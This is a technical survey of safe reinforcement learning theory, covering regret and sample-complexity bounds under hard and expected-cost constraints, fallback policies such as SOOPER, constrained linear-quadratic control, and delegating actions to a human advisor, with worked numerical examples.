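*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies episodes in which every transition has an unknown cost between 0 and 1 that must not exceed a known limit. An action is unsafe if any transition it could lead to would exceed the limit, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe. In one example, an action at the third step meets the limit but leads to an unsafe state at the fifth step, whatever the agent does at the fourth.

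Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the last step of the episode. It certifies an action only if

- the pessimistic estimate of the action's cost is within the limit for every possible next state;
- every possible next state is already in the certified set for the next step.

This is the backward calculation of a safe set, with pessimistic estimates in place of known failures. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and a robot can turn left into a corridor or turn right. A right turn takes it into the corridor with probability 0.95 and onto a ramp with probability 0.05. Crossing the corridor has an estimated cost of 0.3 and leaving the ramp 0.45, each with a confidence width of 0.1. Adding the width gives pessimistic costs of 0.4 and 0.55. The ramp's exceeds the limit, so the robot may not turn right, even if the turn itself has a low cost. Once the width for the ramp falls to 0.04, its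 pessimistic cost is 0.49 and the robot may turn right.

The algorithm assumes that costs are linear in known features, so the robot can reduce that width using data from other places, without visiting the ramp.

Exploration is also harder because the learner may know the safety cost of the best first action exactly and still be unable to take it, having not yet certified the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three bonuses to its value estimates, besides the usual one for unfamiliar actions. They reward uncertainty about the safety of the next transition, of later parts of the episode, and of the first step, which determines what the agent can reach afterwards. They serve the same purpose as the wide reward intervals in OPB.

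The results rest on several assumptions:

- Transition probabilities and costs are linear in m known features of the state, action and next state, and the learner knows the rewards.
- The learner knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how probable they are.
- It knows a safe policy from the start, including the cost of a transition at each step.
- The features are star-convex, meaning that every point on the line from a known safe action's features to a candidate's belongs to an available action.
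- Small changes in features have only small effects on rewards and later transitions.

The second assumption is hard to relax. If the list of next states omits a dangerous one, the agent may enter it. If the list includes a dangerous state that cannot occur, the agent may never try the best action, in which case its regret grows linearly. The last assumption matters because the learner may certify an action very close to the best one but not the best one itself. If rewards could jump between the two, the agent might lose a large amount of reward in every episode.

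### What a small margin costs

With T episodes of H steps, the regret of LSVI-NEW is of order

m^1.5 × H³√T / e,

up to logarithmic factors. (The paper writes d for the number of features.) Here e is the margin left for exploration. It equals the limit, minus the highest cost at any step of the known safe policy, minus an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. If the limit is 0.5, the known policy costs up to 0.2 and the allowance is 0.1, then e is 0.2. An allowance of 0.3 would leave no margin, so a very unpredictable system can make the bound useless even when the known policy is cheap.

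With five features, ten steps per episode and e = 0.2, the rate falls below HT, the most a learner can lose, after about 31 million episodes. The rate that Shi and colleagues quote for learning without constraints, mH²√T, falls below HT after 2,500 episodes. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

The paper also proves that every safe algorithm can suffer a regret of at least

the larger of mH√T/(16√2) and H/(24e²),

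provided T is at least 32 times this amount. Shi and colleagues conclude that the dependence on the margin is necessary. Some dependence is, but the term with e doesn't grow with T, and the condition on T keeps the proven loss at or below 1/32 of a unit of reward per episode. They put the gap between their two bounds at a factor of H²√m, which leaves out the margin. Counting it can widen the gap by a further factor of 1/e, or five in the example. The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi does multiply √T by the inverse of a margin, but it covers limits on expected cost, not on every transition.

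### When intermediate actions do not exist

Star convexity fails in ordinary driving. A car at an intersection can wait for oncoming traffic or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it, but the speeds in between would cause a collision. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why the older proofs fail.

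The learner estimates a state's value from the best action it has certified as safe there. Suppose larger actions bring more reward but also a higher safety cost, and the available actions run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If the learner can only just certify 2/3, a tiny increase in the estimated cost rules out the whole upper range, and the best certified action drops to 1/3. If the actions between 1/3 and 2/3 were also available, the best certified action would fall only slightly.

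Such jumps matter because the proof must hold for every value function the learner might form. The proof covers these functions with a finite collection of representative ones, and the confidence widths grow with the size of that collection. In the paper's version of this example, the collection needs at least as many functions as there are states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, used a count from problems without constraints. Roknilamouki and colleagues point out that this count is invalid even for star-convex features, because the certified actions change with the data, and they supply a correct one. The corrected count multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √log(1/d), where d is the initial margin. With d = 0.01, that is a factor of about 2.1, which is small compared with the factor of 1/d = 100 already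 in the bound.

For feature spaces with gaps, two local conditions replace star convexity. All feature points within a small distance ε of the known safe action must be available. From any action whose cost lies within ι of the limit, the learner must also be able to move towards the safe action until the cost has fallen by ι. Elsewhere the space can have any shape.

Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, begins with random actions at distance ε from the safe one. These are certain to meet the limit, because such a small change in features cannot use up the margin. By the end of this phase, small changes in the estimates no longer add or remove large parts of the certified set. The algorithm then chooses certified actions optimistically, and its total regret is of order

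(1 + 1/d) × √(log(1/d) × m³H⁴T) + 1/(ε²ι²).

The last term can be very large. With five features and ε = ι = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 8 million exploratory episodes. In a simulation of the merging task, 2,000 were enough for sublinear regret, and the learner never broke its constraint. But a separate, already trained module handled collision avoidance, and the learner's own constraint was to stay in lane.

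NCS-LSVI also assumes a known safe action in every state, which rules out dead ends. LSVI-NEW allows dead ends but requires star convexity. Neither theorem covers a car that must choose between two separate manoeuvres and can also get into a position from which no manoeuvre is safe.

### Switching to a prior policy in continuous systems

In a continuous system with normally distributed noise, every next state is possible, so LSVI-NEW certifies nothing if any state is unsafe. One alternative is to return to a limit on expected cost and check it at every step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER, developed at ETH Zurich. SOOPER limits the expected discounted cost of an episode, so it doesn't guarantee that each state is safe. The paper leaves constraints on particular states to future work.

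SOOPER starts from a conservative policy that the operator has trained in a simulator or on old data, and uses it as both baseline and fallback. It also learns a model of the system's dynamics that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each state and action.

From the model it calculates Q(s, a), a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior from then on. Each step's cost includes a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. At step t, the learned policy may act if

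cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < budget,

and otherwise the prior acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the discounted cost so far is 6 and γᵗ is 0.8. If Q is 4, the total is 9.2 and the learned policy may proceed. If Q is 6, the total is 10.8 and the prior takes over. The recovery-based shield of Goodall and Belardinelli also predicts what happens after a handover, but it asks whether the fallback can return to a safe set, not what it would cost.

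The proof requires a large penalty. The formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by 5,940 for a system with four state dimensions, γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, if the model's confidence factor is 2 and its kernel bound is 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 to the cost of a step, which is otherwise at most 1. As with C-SquareCB, the safety proof would not hold with a smaller constant.

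### Why the prior's value matters for planning

SOOPER improves its policy on simulated runs of the learned model. A run ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that state.

Ignoring discounting, suppose a policy collects a reward of 30 before the handover and the prior would collect another 20, for a total of 50. A policy that collects 60 without a handover is better, and one that collects 45 is worse. If the handover added no reward, the first policy would count for only 30, and the agent would prefer the one that collects 45. In the method of Wagener and colleagues, the designer chooses the penalty for an intervention. Using the prior's value instead keeps the simulated reward in line with the reward in the real system. Because the estimate is pessimistic, a policy collects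 at least as much reward in the real system as in a planning problem with the true dynamics.

The planning objective also includes a bonus for model uncertainty, because the agent needs data about promising behaviour and data that would let it certify more policies as safe, even where the reward looks low. Earlier methods typically collected the second kind of data in a separate phase that ignored reward, while SOOPER combines both in one objective. The part of the bonus meant to enlarge the set of safe policies is discounted by √γᵗ instead of γᵗ, so late steps count for more. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor at step 200 is 0.37 for this part and 0.13 for the other.

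Wendl and colleagues split each episode's regret into the loss from planning with an imperfect model and the loss the best safe policy would incur if the switching rule interrupted it. With a fixed shield, the second loss would persist. Here it shrinks, because better data make the cost estimates less pessimistic and the prior takes over less often.

The total regret over T episodes is at most of order

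Γ^3.5 × √T,

where Γ, the information gain, measures how much the data can still teach the learner about the dynamics. Γ itself grows with T, and regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about T^(1/7). That holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones. Even an information gain of 10 multiplies √T by about 3,160, so the rate exceeds T for the first 10 million episodes.

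The proof assumes normally distributed noise, a system the operator can reset, and dynamics, rewards and costs that change smoothly, with known constants. The model's intervals must contain the true dynamics at every state and action throughout training. The prior policy must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and its expected cost from each state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This last condition is hard to meet for a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator.

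### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the statistical model with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this measure is reliable, so the experiments are the main evidence that it is.

SOOPER was compared with three other methods on five simulated tasks that involved transferring a prior policy to a system with different dynamics. The others were the method of Wagener and colleagues and two constrained learners without safety guarantees during training, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Each method started from the same prior and ran with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within the budget throughout training.

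SOOPER met the cost limit in two further simulations. In the first, it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions and improved substantially on it. In the second, it started from a policy whose only input was three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel images of a pole on a cart, and came close to optimal performance.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in steering and position measurement. The prior came from a simulator. Averaged over five seeds, SOOPER met the cost constraint throughout training on the real car and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward.

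These results support the switching rule on systems far too complex for exact safe-set calculations. The reported simulation costs are averages, usually over 128 runs, so they don't show that every run stayed within budget. The experiments also measured undiscounted cost, whereas the theorem limits discounted cost.

### Linear systems with limits on the state

Control engineers have sharper results for linear systems. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the next state is

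xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u the control and w random noise. Each step has a cost that grows with the squares of x and u, so regret here means extra cost. A thermostat is a simple example: x is the distance from the desired temperature and u is the heating or cooling. The learner doesn't know A and B, and it has to keep the temperature within limits while it finds them out.

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps of a single run without resets. The safety limits must hold for every possible sequence of disturbances, which requires bounded noise. The paper measures regret against the best safe linear controller of the form u = −Kx, with K fixed.

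Two controllers can each be safe when they run alone and still break the limits when the learner switches between them, because the state after the switch still carries the effects of the first controller. Li and colleagues therefore change the policy gradually and tighten the limits slightly to leave room for the change. Anyone who updates a shield or policy during operation needs a similar precaution.

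A linear controller can be a weak standard of comparison. Suppose a system has A = B = 1, noise with a variance of 1 and a cost of x² + u² per step, and its expected next state must stay between −2 and 2. If the noise is normally distributed, x can take any value, so the only safe linear controller is K = 1, which cancels the whole deviation at every step and has an average cost of 2 per step. Without the safety limits, the best choice is K ≈ 0.62, with an average cost of 1.62.

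Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compare the learner with truncated linear controllers instead. Such a controller applies −Kx if that keeps the expected next state within the limits, and otherwise applies just enough control to bring it to the limit. In the example, K = 0.62 is within the limits at x = 4, where the expected next state is about 1.5. At x = 6 the expected next state would be about 2.3, above the limit of 2, so the controller applies −4 instead of −3.7. These corrections are so rare that the average cost stays close to 1.62. Over 10,000 steps, a learner with no regret against the best safe linear controller could therefore still have a total cost about 3,800 higher than that of a truncated controller.

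Against this stronger standard, Schiffer and Janson prove regret of order √T, but only for systems with one state variable and one control. Their 2024 paper had shown T^(2/3) for a general class of comparison controllers, and √T when the noise has a wide enough range. The newer algorithm explores for about √T steps and then treats two cases separately:

- **Noise small relative to the limits.** The learner uses the best unconstrained controller and corrects it where necessary. Over 10,000 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, corrections occur on at most 10% of steps and cost 0.1 each, for a total of 100, or √T.
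- **Noise large relative to the limits.** The controller often has to depart from −Kx, and this speeds up learning. As long as u is always the same multiple of x, the data reveal only the combined effect of A and B. Each correction breaks that pattern and helps to separate them.

Tight limits can therefore reduce regret, at least in one dimension. No algorithm can improve on √T regret in general, because a problem with very loose limits is effectively unconstrained, and √T is the best possible rate for unconstrained problems.

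Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, reach √T regret in several dimensions by relaxing the constraint so that each limit need only hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. In a settled linear system with normally distributed noise, this constraint is a limit on variance. For example, if a quantity may exceed 2 on at most 5% of steps, its variance can be at most (2/1.645)² ≈ 1.48.

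The algorithm first finds the policy with the lowest optimistic cost, then moves it towards a known safe policy until the pessimistic variance meets the limit. For example, if the pessimistic variance is 1.8 for the optimistic policy and 1.0 for the safe one, the algorithm can go 60% of the way from the safe policy to the optimistic one. This applies the earlier mixing argument from bandits to variances. Regret is measured against the best linear controller that meets the same limits.

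| Work | Limit at each step | Dimensions | Comparison controller | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Must hold for every possible disturbance | Several | Best safe linear | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | On the expected next state | One | Best truncated linear | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Must hold with probability 1 − δ | Several | Best linear under the same limits | √T |

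The better rate in the last row holds under a weaker safety guarantee. With δ = 0.01, the constraint permits up to about 10,000 violations over a million steps. In several dimensions, when limits must hold under every disturbance, the best rate Hutchinson and colleagues report is still T^(2/3).

### What to check before relying on a bound

An operator can test the main assumptions before the first run, although a passed test is evidence and not proof.

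- **Smoothness.** Compare what happens after nearly identical states and actions. If the outcomes sometimes differ sharply, there is probably a jump, such as a tyre losing grip, and a bound that relies on a known smoothness constant doesn't apply there. If the algorithm blends actions, check that the blends exist.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** Hold back whole runs from training and count how often the true next state falls outside the predicted interval. Count separately near the limits and in recently reached states, because a good average can hide failures there. Even if each interval is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one error.
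- **A valid fallback.** Start the fallback from the states in which it would take over, with realistic delays. At 60 decisions a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds means that the handover comes three decisions late.
- **A known safe start.** Confirm that the initial range of models includes the real system and that the first policy keeps its margin under all of them. Check the starting state too. The guarantee of Li and colleagues applies near the target state, so they suggest using another controller to bring a distant system there first.

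## Counting the samples for a safe, near-optimal policy

Sometimes only the final policy has to be safe, which is a weaker requirement than zero violations in every episode. A simulated crash harms nobody, for example, and a web service may accept some overspending during a trial period. The learner may then try dangerous actions and measure their effects, and the main resource it needs is data.

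*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) bounds the number of samples needed to learn a safe, near-optimal policy. It assumes the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about, and counts each returned state as one sample.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy has to earn within ε of the best safe policy. There are two versions of the safety requirement:

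- **Relaxed feasibility:** the policy's expected cost may exceed the threshold by up to ε.
- **Strict feasibility:** the policy's expected cost may not exceed the threshold at all.

For S states, A actions, discount factor γ and Slater margin ρ (ζ in the paper), the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues needs the following number of samples, up to logarithmic factors:

- relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)
- strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²)

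The relaxed rate equals the lower bound for unconstrained MDPs, so a learner that may exceed the threshold slightly needs about as much data as one with no threshold. For strict feasibility, the paper proves a lower bound of the same order as its upper bound when γ is close to 1 and both ε and δ are small.

In these formulas, ε and ρ refer to discounted totals, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the totals by 1−γ turns them into per-step averages between 0 and 1. From here on, ε and ρ are on this per-step scale, so the rates become SA/((1−γ)ε²) and SA/((1−γ)ε²ρ²). The second is larger by a factor of 1/ρ².

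### Where the factor 1/ρ² comes from

Suppose the learner's estimate of a policy's cost may be wrong by up to e. To be sure of staying below the threshold τ, the learner has to aim for an estimated cost of τ − e, which reduces its reward.

The mixing argument limits the loss. The best safe policy costs at most τ and the most cautious policy costs τ − ρ. Using the cautious policy in a share e/ρ of runs brings the expected cost down to τ − e. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loses at most e/ρ. To keep the loss below ε, the learner needs

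e ≤ ερ.

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the learner has to estimate costs to within 0.01. Under relaxed feasibility, an accuracy of about 0.1 is enough, because the final policy may exceed the cost limit by that much. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the tenfold gain in accuracy requires 100 times as many samples.

A small example shows that a cost error can have such a large effect. One option earns 1 and has cost τ + 0.1, and the other earns 0 and has cost τ − 0.1. The best safe policy chooses each option half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

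- If the learner overestimates the cheap option's cost by 0.01, it has to choose that option 52.6% of the time and earns only 0.474. The loss of 0.026 is more than twice the error.
- If it underestimates the cost by 0.01, it chooses the cheap option 47.6% of the time and exceeds the threshold by about 0.005.

The lower bound uses a larger version of this problem with many branches, where one action in one branch may keep the agent in a rewarding state slightly longer than the other actions do. The direct gain in reward is only of order ερ, so an unconstrained learner could ignore it. But the longer stay also makes the constraint easier to satisfy, so the agent can enter the rewarding state more often, which raises its reward by about ε. The learner doesn't know which action this is, so it has to test every action in every branch to an accuracy of order ερ.

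### A full count for the warehouse robot

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues has four steps:

1. It draws N samples for each state and action and estimates the transition probabilities.
2. It loosens the threshold by 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility, or tightens it by ερ/40 for strict feasibility.
3. It solves a series of ordinary MDPs in which the reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the penalty weight λ after each one, as other primal-dual methods do.
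4. It returns a mixture of all these policies. At the start of each run, the operator draws one of them at random and follows it.

The third step reduces the number of samples needed. The algorithm rounds λ to a fixed grid, so only a limited set of policies can arise, and the estimates have to be accurate only for those policies. The best earlier method of this kind needed accurate estimates of every transition probability, which took S² samples, while this one takes S.

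The warehouse robot again has 10 states and 4 actions, but a discount factor of 0.9 replaces the ten-step episodes. Per step, its cost limit is 0.3 and its Slater margin ρ is 0.1. The operator wants ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. According to the proofs, these values of N are sufficient:

- relaxed: N = 64C / ((1−γ)ε²) = 64,000 × C
- strict: N = 2,500C / ((1−γ)ε²ρ²) = 250,000,000 × C

C is a logarithmic factor, about 3,870 in the relaxed case and 4,810 in the strict one. Multiplying N by the 40 pairs of states and actions gives the total:

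| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without constants and logarithms | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Samples sufficient for the proof | 9.9 billion | 48 trillion |
| Time at a million samples a second | 2.7 hours | 18 months |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly 5,000. A factor of 100 comes from 1/ρ², and the remaining factor of nearly 50 comes from larger constants and logarithms in the strict proof, which a more careful proof might reduce. The lower bound doesn't specify its constant, so the robot could need far fewer than 48 trillion samples.

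The count assumes that the operator knows ρ, which Vaswani and colleagues also show how to estimate. The learner ignores reward, looks for the policy with the largest safety margin, and keeps halving its permitted error until the estimated margin is at least nine times that error. The estimate is then within 20% of ρ. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about SA/((1−γ)ρ²) samples, or 40,000 for the robot. That is 1% of the strict rate, so it makes sense to estimate ρ first. If no policy has any margin, the search never ends, so the operator has to decide in advance when to stop.

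### Learning online or without resets

A robot or a web service can't jump to any state it likes. It has to reach a state before it can learn about it. In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, showed that this need not change the rate. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, had studied systems that run without end and have to limit their long-run average cost. With ε and ρ as averages per step, the rates are:

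| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Does a lower bound match the strict rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted | SA/((1−γ)ε²) samples | SA/((1−γ)ε²ρ²) samples | Yes |
| Online, episodes of H steps | SAH/ε² episodes | SAH/(ε²ρ²) episodes | Yes, if the simulator bound carries over to episodes |
| Simulator, long-run average | SA(B+H)/ε² samples | SA(B+H)/(ε²ρ²) samples | Yes, for learners that sample every state and action equally often |

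When ε and ρ refer to the total for an episode, the online rates are SAH³/ε² and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). For the robot with ten-step episodes, these rates give 40,000 and 4 million episodes, ignoring constants. At one episode a minute, that is 28 days and 7.6 years.

The constants again make the real figures much larger. The algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated cost. In a run of 4 million episodes, one part of this allowance alone exceeds 1, the maximum cost of a step, until the robot has tried a given action in a given state about 28,000 times at the same step of the episode.

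This algorithm may run unsafe policies while it learns, because it uses optimistic estimates of cost where OptPess-LP uses pessimistic ones. For strict feasibility, it offsets this optimism by tightening the threshold by ερ/2. Its final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all episodes. After 4 million episodes, the 40,000 earliest policies, which the robot learned from the least data, still account for 1% of runs. The mixture meets the threshold only on average, because policies below the threshold offset those above it, as in weak regret.

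The relaxed rate matches a lower bound for episodes without constraints. For the strict rate, Liu, Li and Yang rely on the simulator bound of Vaswani and colleagues. A learner with a simulator can imitate an online learner, so online learning can't need fewer samples than the simulator bound. Liu, Li and Yang convert that bound from discounted problems to episodes instead of proving a new one, so the dependence on H is less certain than the factor 1/ρ².

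For long-run averages, H limits how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost beyond the long-run average, and no longer means the length of an episode. B limits the expected time until the system reaches the states it keeps returning to. Both limits must hold for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the robot needs up to 20 steps to reach its regular round, and its starting point changes the totals by at most 5, then B + H = 25. The rates are then 100,000 samples for relaxed feasibility and 10 million for strict feasibility.

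Both upper bounds also assume that random variation in the transitions doesn't build up too much over time. A lower bound of order SAH/(ε²ρ²) applies to every learner, including those that use earlier samples to decide where to sample next, but the lower bound with B applies only to learners that sample all states and actions equally often. In the example, a learner that concentrates on informative states might therefore need as little as a fifth of the data given by the upper bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

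The mixture is a more serious problem in this setting because the operator draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If half the weight is on a policy with a cost of 0.2 per step and half on one with a cost of 0.4, the expected cost is 0.3, as required. But a company with one robot has a 50% chance of running at 0.4 permanently. The guarantee of Wei and colleagues suits a large fleet, where the costs average out across robots.

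### What to do when the count is unaffordable

Few operators can wait 18 months for a simulation. They have several ways to reduce the number of samples.

**Accepting a relaxed threshold** is reasonable when the cost is something like energy or delay. For the robot, though, an excess of 0.1 allows a cost of up to 0.4, a third over the limit. Permitting an excess of only 0.01 saves few samples, because the learner then needs the same accuracy as for strict feasibility.

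A relaxed learner can also produce a strictly safe policy if it aims for a lower threshold. If the operator sets both the threshold reduction and the learner's ε to 0.05, the final cost is at most 0.3. The loss in reward is at most 0.05 from the learner, plus 0.05 times the rate at which reward increases per unit of extra permitted cost at the lower threshold. In the worst case, this rate is of order 1/ρ, which is why strict feasibility takes so much data in general. If the rate is 1, the total loss is at most 0.1, as the operator wanted, and the proof then requires about 42 billion samples, or 12 hours. The algorithm's final value of λ estimates this rate. If the estimate is wrong, the policy may earn less reward than expected, but it is still safe.

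**Finding a policy with more margin** can reduce the sample count. If the operator can only show that ρ is at least 0.05 when it is really 0.1, the count is four times too high. A search for a more cautious policy, together with the procedure for estimating ρ, removes this excess. The search can't raise ρ itself, which already describes the most cautious policy available, but better brakes or a slower gear might. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the strict count to about 12 trillion samples, or four and a half months.

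**The final policy can be tested separately.** Most of the 48 trillion samples are needed to prove that the policy is close to the best one. Checking that a single policy is safe takes far fewer. The operator can train on whatever data is available, then run the final policy 15,000 times in the simulator for 66 steps each, about a million steps in all. If the average discounted cost per step is at most 0.289, the true value is at most 0.3 with 95% confidence. The 0.011 margin allows 0.01 for sampling error, by Hoeffding's inequality, and 0.001 for the steps after the 66th. The operator has to choose the policy before the test, because if many candidates are tested, an unsafe one may pass by luck. The test also works for a mixture of policies, as long as each run starts by drawing a new policy from the mixture.

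All these guarantees apply only to the simulated robot. If the simulator gives the wrong next state with probability at most p at each step, the real average cost can differ from the simulated one by up to γp/(1−γ), which is 9p for the robot. An error probability of 0.001 per step can therefore change the cost by 0.009, nearly the whole allowance of ερ = 0.01. An error probability of 0.01 can change it by 0.09, and the operator would have to tighten the threshold by that amount. This would reduce a simulated margin of 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the factor 1/ρ² from 100 to 10,000. More samples don't correct simulator error, so the operator should first compare the simulator's predictions with recorded steps of the real robot and use the results to improve the simulator.

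## Starting without a known safe policy

S-OPS, MA-OPS and the other learners that keep every episode safe start from a baseline policy that the operator already knows is safe. Without one, the first action may be unsafe, and in some problems no algorithm can reduce that risk.

### An action that may be fatal

Suppose a machine has two actions, one cautious and one bold. The cautious action earns 0.5 per round. The bold action earns 1 per round if the world is harmless, but if the world is fatal it destroys the machine, which then earns nothing. The machine can only learn which world it is in by trying the bold action.

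The learner makes the same observations in both worlds until it tries the bold action, so the probability p that it tries the action within T rounds is the same in both.

- In the fatal world, the learner destroys the machine with probability p.
- In the harmless world, it never tries the bold action with probability 1 − p and then loses 0.5 in every round. Its expected regret is at least 0.5 × (1 − p) × T.

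A learner that must never fail has p = 0, so its regret in the harmless world is 0.5T. Accepting a 5% risk of destruction hardly helps, because it lowers the minimum regret over 10,000 rounds only from 5,000 to 4,750.

The cautious action is a good baseline here, but taking it gives the learner no information about the bold one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version without a baseline. In one world, action a earns 1 per round and action b leads to a trap, a state with no exit and no reward. In the other world, the two actions swap roles. Whatever probabilities the learner assigns to the two actions in the first round, it falls into the trap immediately with probability at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of them.

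Both examples prove that an algorithm cannot make up for missing information. In a real system, that information might be available from a manual, a sensor or a person who knows the machine.

The hard constraint, not regret, rules out the trial. If the operator puts the chance of the fatal world at 1%, trying the bold action at the start of 10,000 rounds gains about 5,000 with probability 99% and loses 5,000 with probability 1%. The average gain is about 4,900, so an operator who cared only about expected reward would try it.

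### Tolerating some violations

If a violation wastes money or time and the system can restart in the next episode, the learner can find a safe policy by running unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for this case. The operator has to know that some policy achieves a specific cost c₀ below the threshold τ, but doesn't have to know which policy.

In episode k, the algorithm aims for a cost of τ − εₖ, where τ is the safety threshold and εₖ shrinks roughly like 1/√k. It estimates costs optimistically, so early episodes may exceed the threshold, but the lower target makes up for this later. The total violation, in which safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

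For the warehouse robot with ten-step episodes, suppose the operator knows that a cost of 2 is achievable. The proof takes effect once εₖ has fallen to half the margin, or 0.5. With δ = 0.05, that takes about 170 billion episodes. Until then, the proof allows for the largest possible excess, 7 per episode, so the constant is more than a trillion, which is too large to limit the violation in any run the robot could complete.

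CV-OPS, from Stradi and colleagues, requires only that some policy stays strictly below the threshold. It has three stages:

1. **Search.** The algorithm ignores reward and looks for policies with low cost. If there are several constraints, a second algorithm shifts the emphasis to whichever one the policies violate most.
2. **Stopping test.** The search ends when the total margin so far is clearly larger than learning errors and chance could explain.
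3. **Safe learning.** An equal mixture of all the policies from the search becomes the baseline, and S-OPS takes over. With high probability, the margin that the algorithm guarantees for this baseline is at least ρ/2.

With high probability, violations occur only during the search. The proven bound on the search's length is of order 1/ρ⁴, and so is the bound on total violation, which here does not let slack in the constraint offset violations.

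The 1/ρ⁴ dependence is probably too pessimistic. After t episodes, the total margin is at least ρt − C√(t log t) for some constant C, and the search ends when the margin exceeds a threshold that also grows like √(t log t). Solving for t shows that the search takes on the order of 1/ρ² episodes, times a logarithm. Stradi and colleagues note that their bound would fall to 1/ρ² if the search used an algorithm without the logarithm in its regret. Halving ρ multiplies a 1/ρ⁴ bound by 16 and a 1/ρ² bound by about four.

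If every policy has a cost of at least τ, then ρ = 0 and the search never ends. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) avoids the search with an algorithm called WC-OPS, which permits every policy that could be safe according to the data so far. With high probability, this set always contains the truly safe policies, so the learner needs no margin. A permitted policy may exceed the threshold, but only by an amount that shrinks as the estimates improve. These excesses add up to a total violation of order √T.

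The OptCMDP algorithm had already reached the same rates in 2020 for rewards and costs drawn from fixed distributions. In synthetic experiments, WC-OPS had similar regret to OptCMDP and significantly less violation. WC-OPS can also handle costs that change arbitrarily between episodes, but in that case it guarantees only a fraction of the best unconstrained reward.

| Algorithm | What the operator must know | Total violation | Regret |
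|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost c₀ below τ that some policy achieves | Order 1/(τ − c₀)², with cancellation | √T/(τ − c₀) + 1/(τ − c₀)² |
| CV-OPS | Some policy stays strictly below τ | Order 1/ρ⁴, without cancellation | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ for ρ below 1 |
| WC-OPS | Some policy meets τ | Order √T, without cancellation | √T |

The rates leave out logarithms and the factors for states, actions and episode length.

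For many episodes, a bounded violation can be larger than one that grows as √T. With ρ = 0.1, 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000, and √T reaches this figure only after 100 million episodes. If the true rate for CV-OPS is 1/ρ², the figure is 100, and √T reaches it after 10,000 episodes. CV-OPS also has higher regret, and some of this is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues prove that a learner whose violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of order √T/ρ in some problems.

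### Asking an advisor to act

None of these methods helps if the first violation destroys the machine. The learner then needs outside information, which in theoretical work usually comes from a person who can act in its place. A useful guarantee covers both the learner's performance and the number of requests for help, and these requests should become rare as the learner gains experience.

Kosoy's learner begins with a finite list of N hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, and one of them is true. Under each hypothesis, the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with a probability of more than ε. The learner proceeds as follows:

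1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and finds the best policy for it.
2. It takes that policy's action only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates the action to the advisor.
3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a limit η.
4. After a fixed number of steps, it draws again.

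In the first example, one bold action by the advisor proves that the world is harmless. If ε = 0.1, the chance that the advisor chooses the cautious action 44 times in a row in the harmless world is at most about 1%, so a learner that sees such a run can soon discard the hypothesis that the world is harmless.

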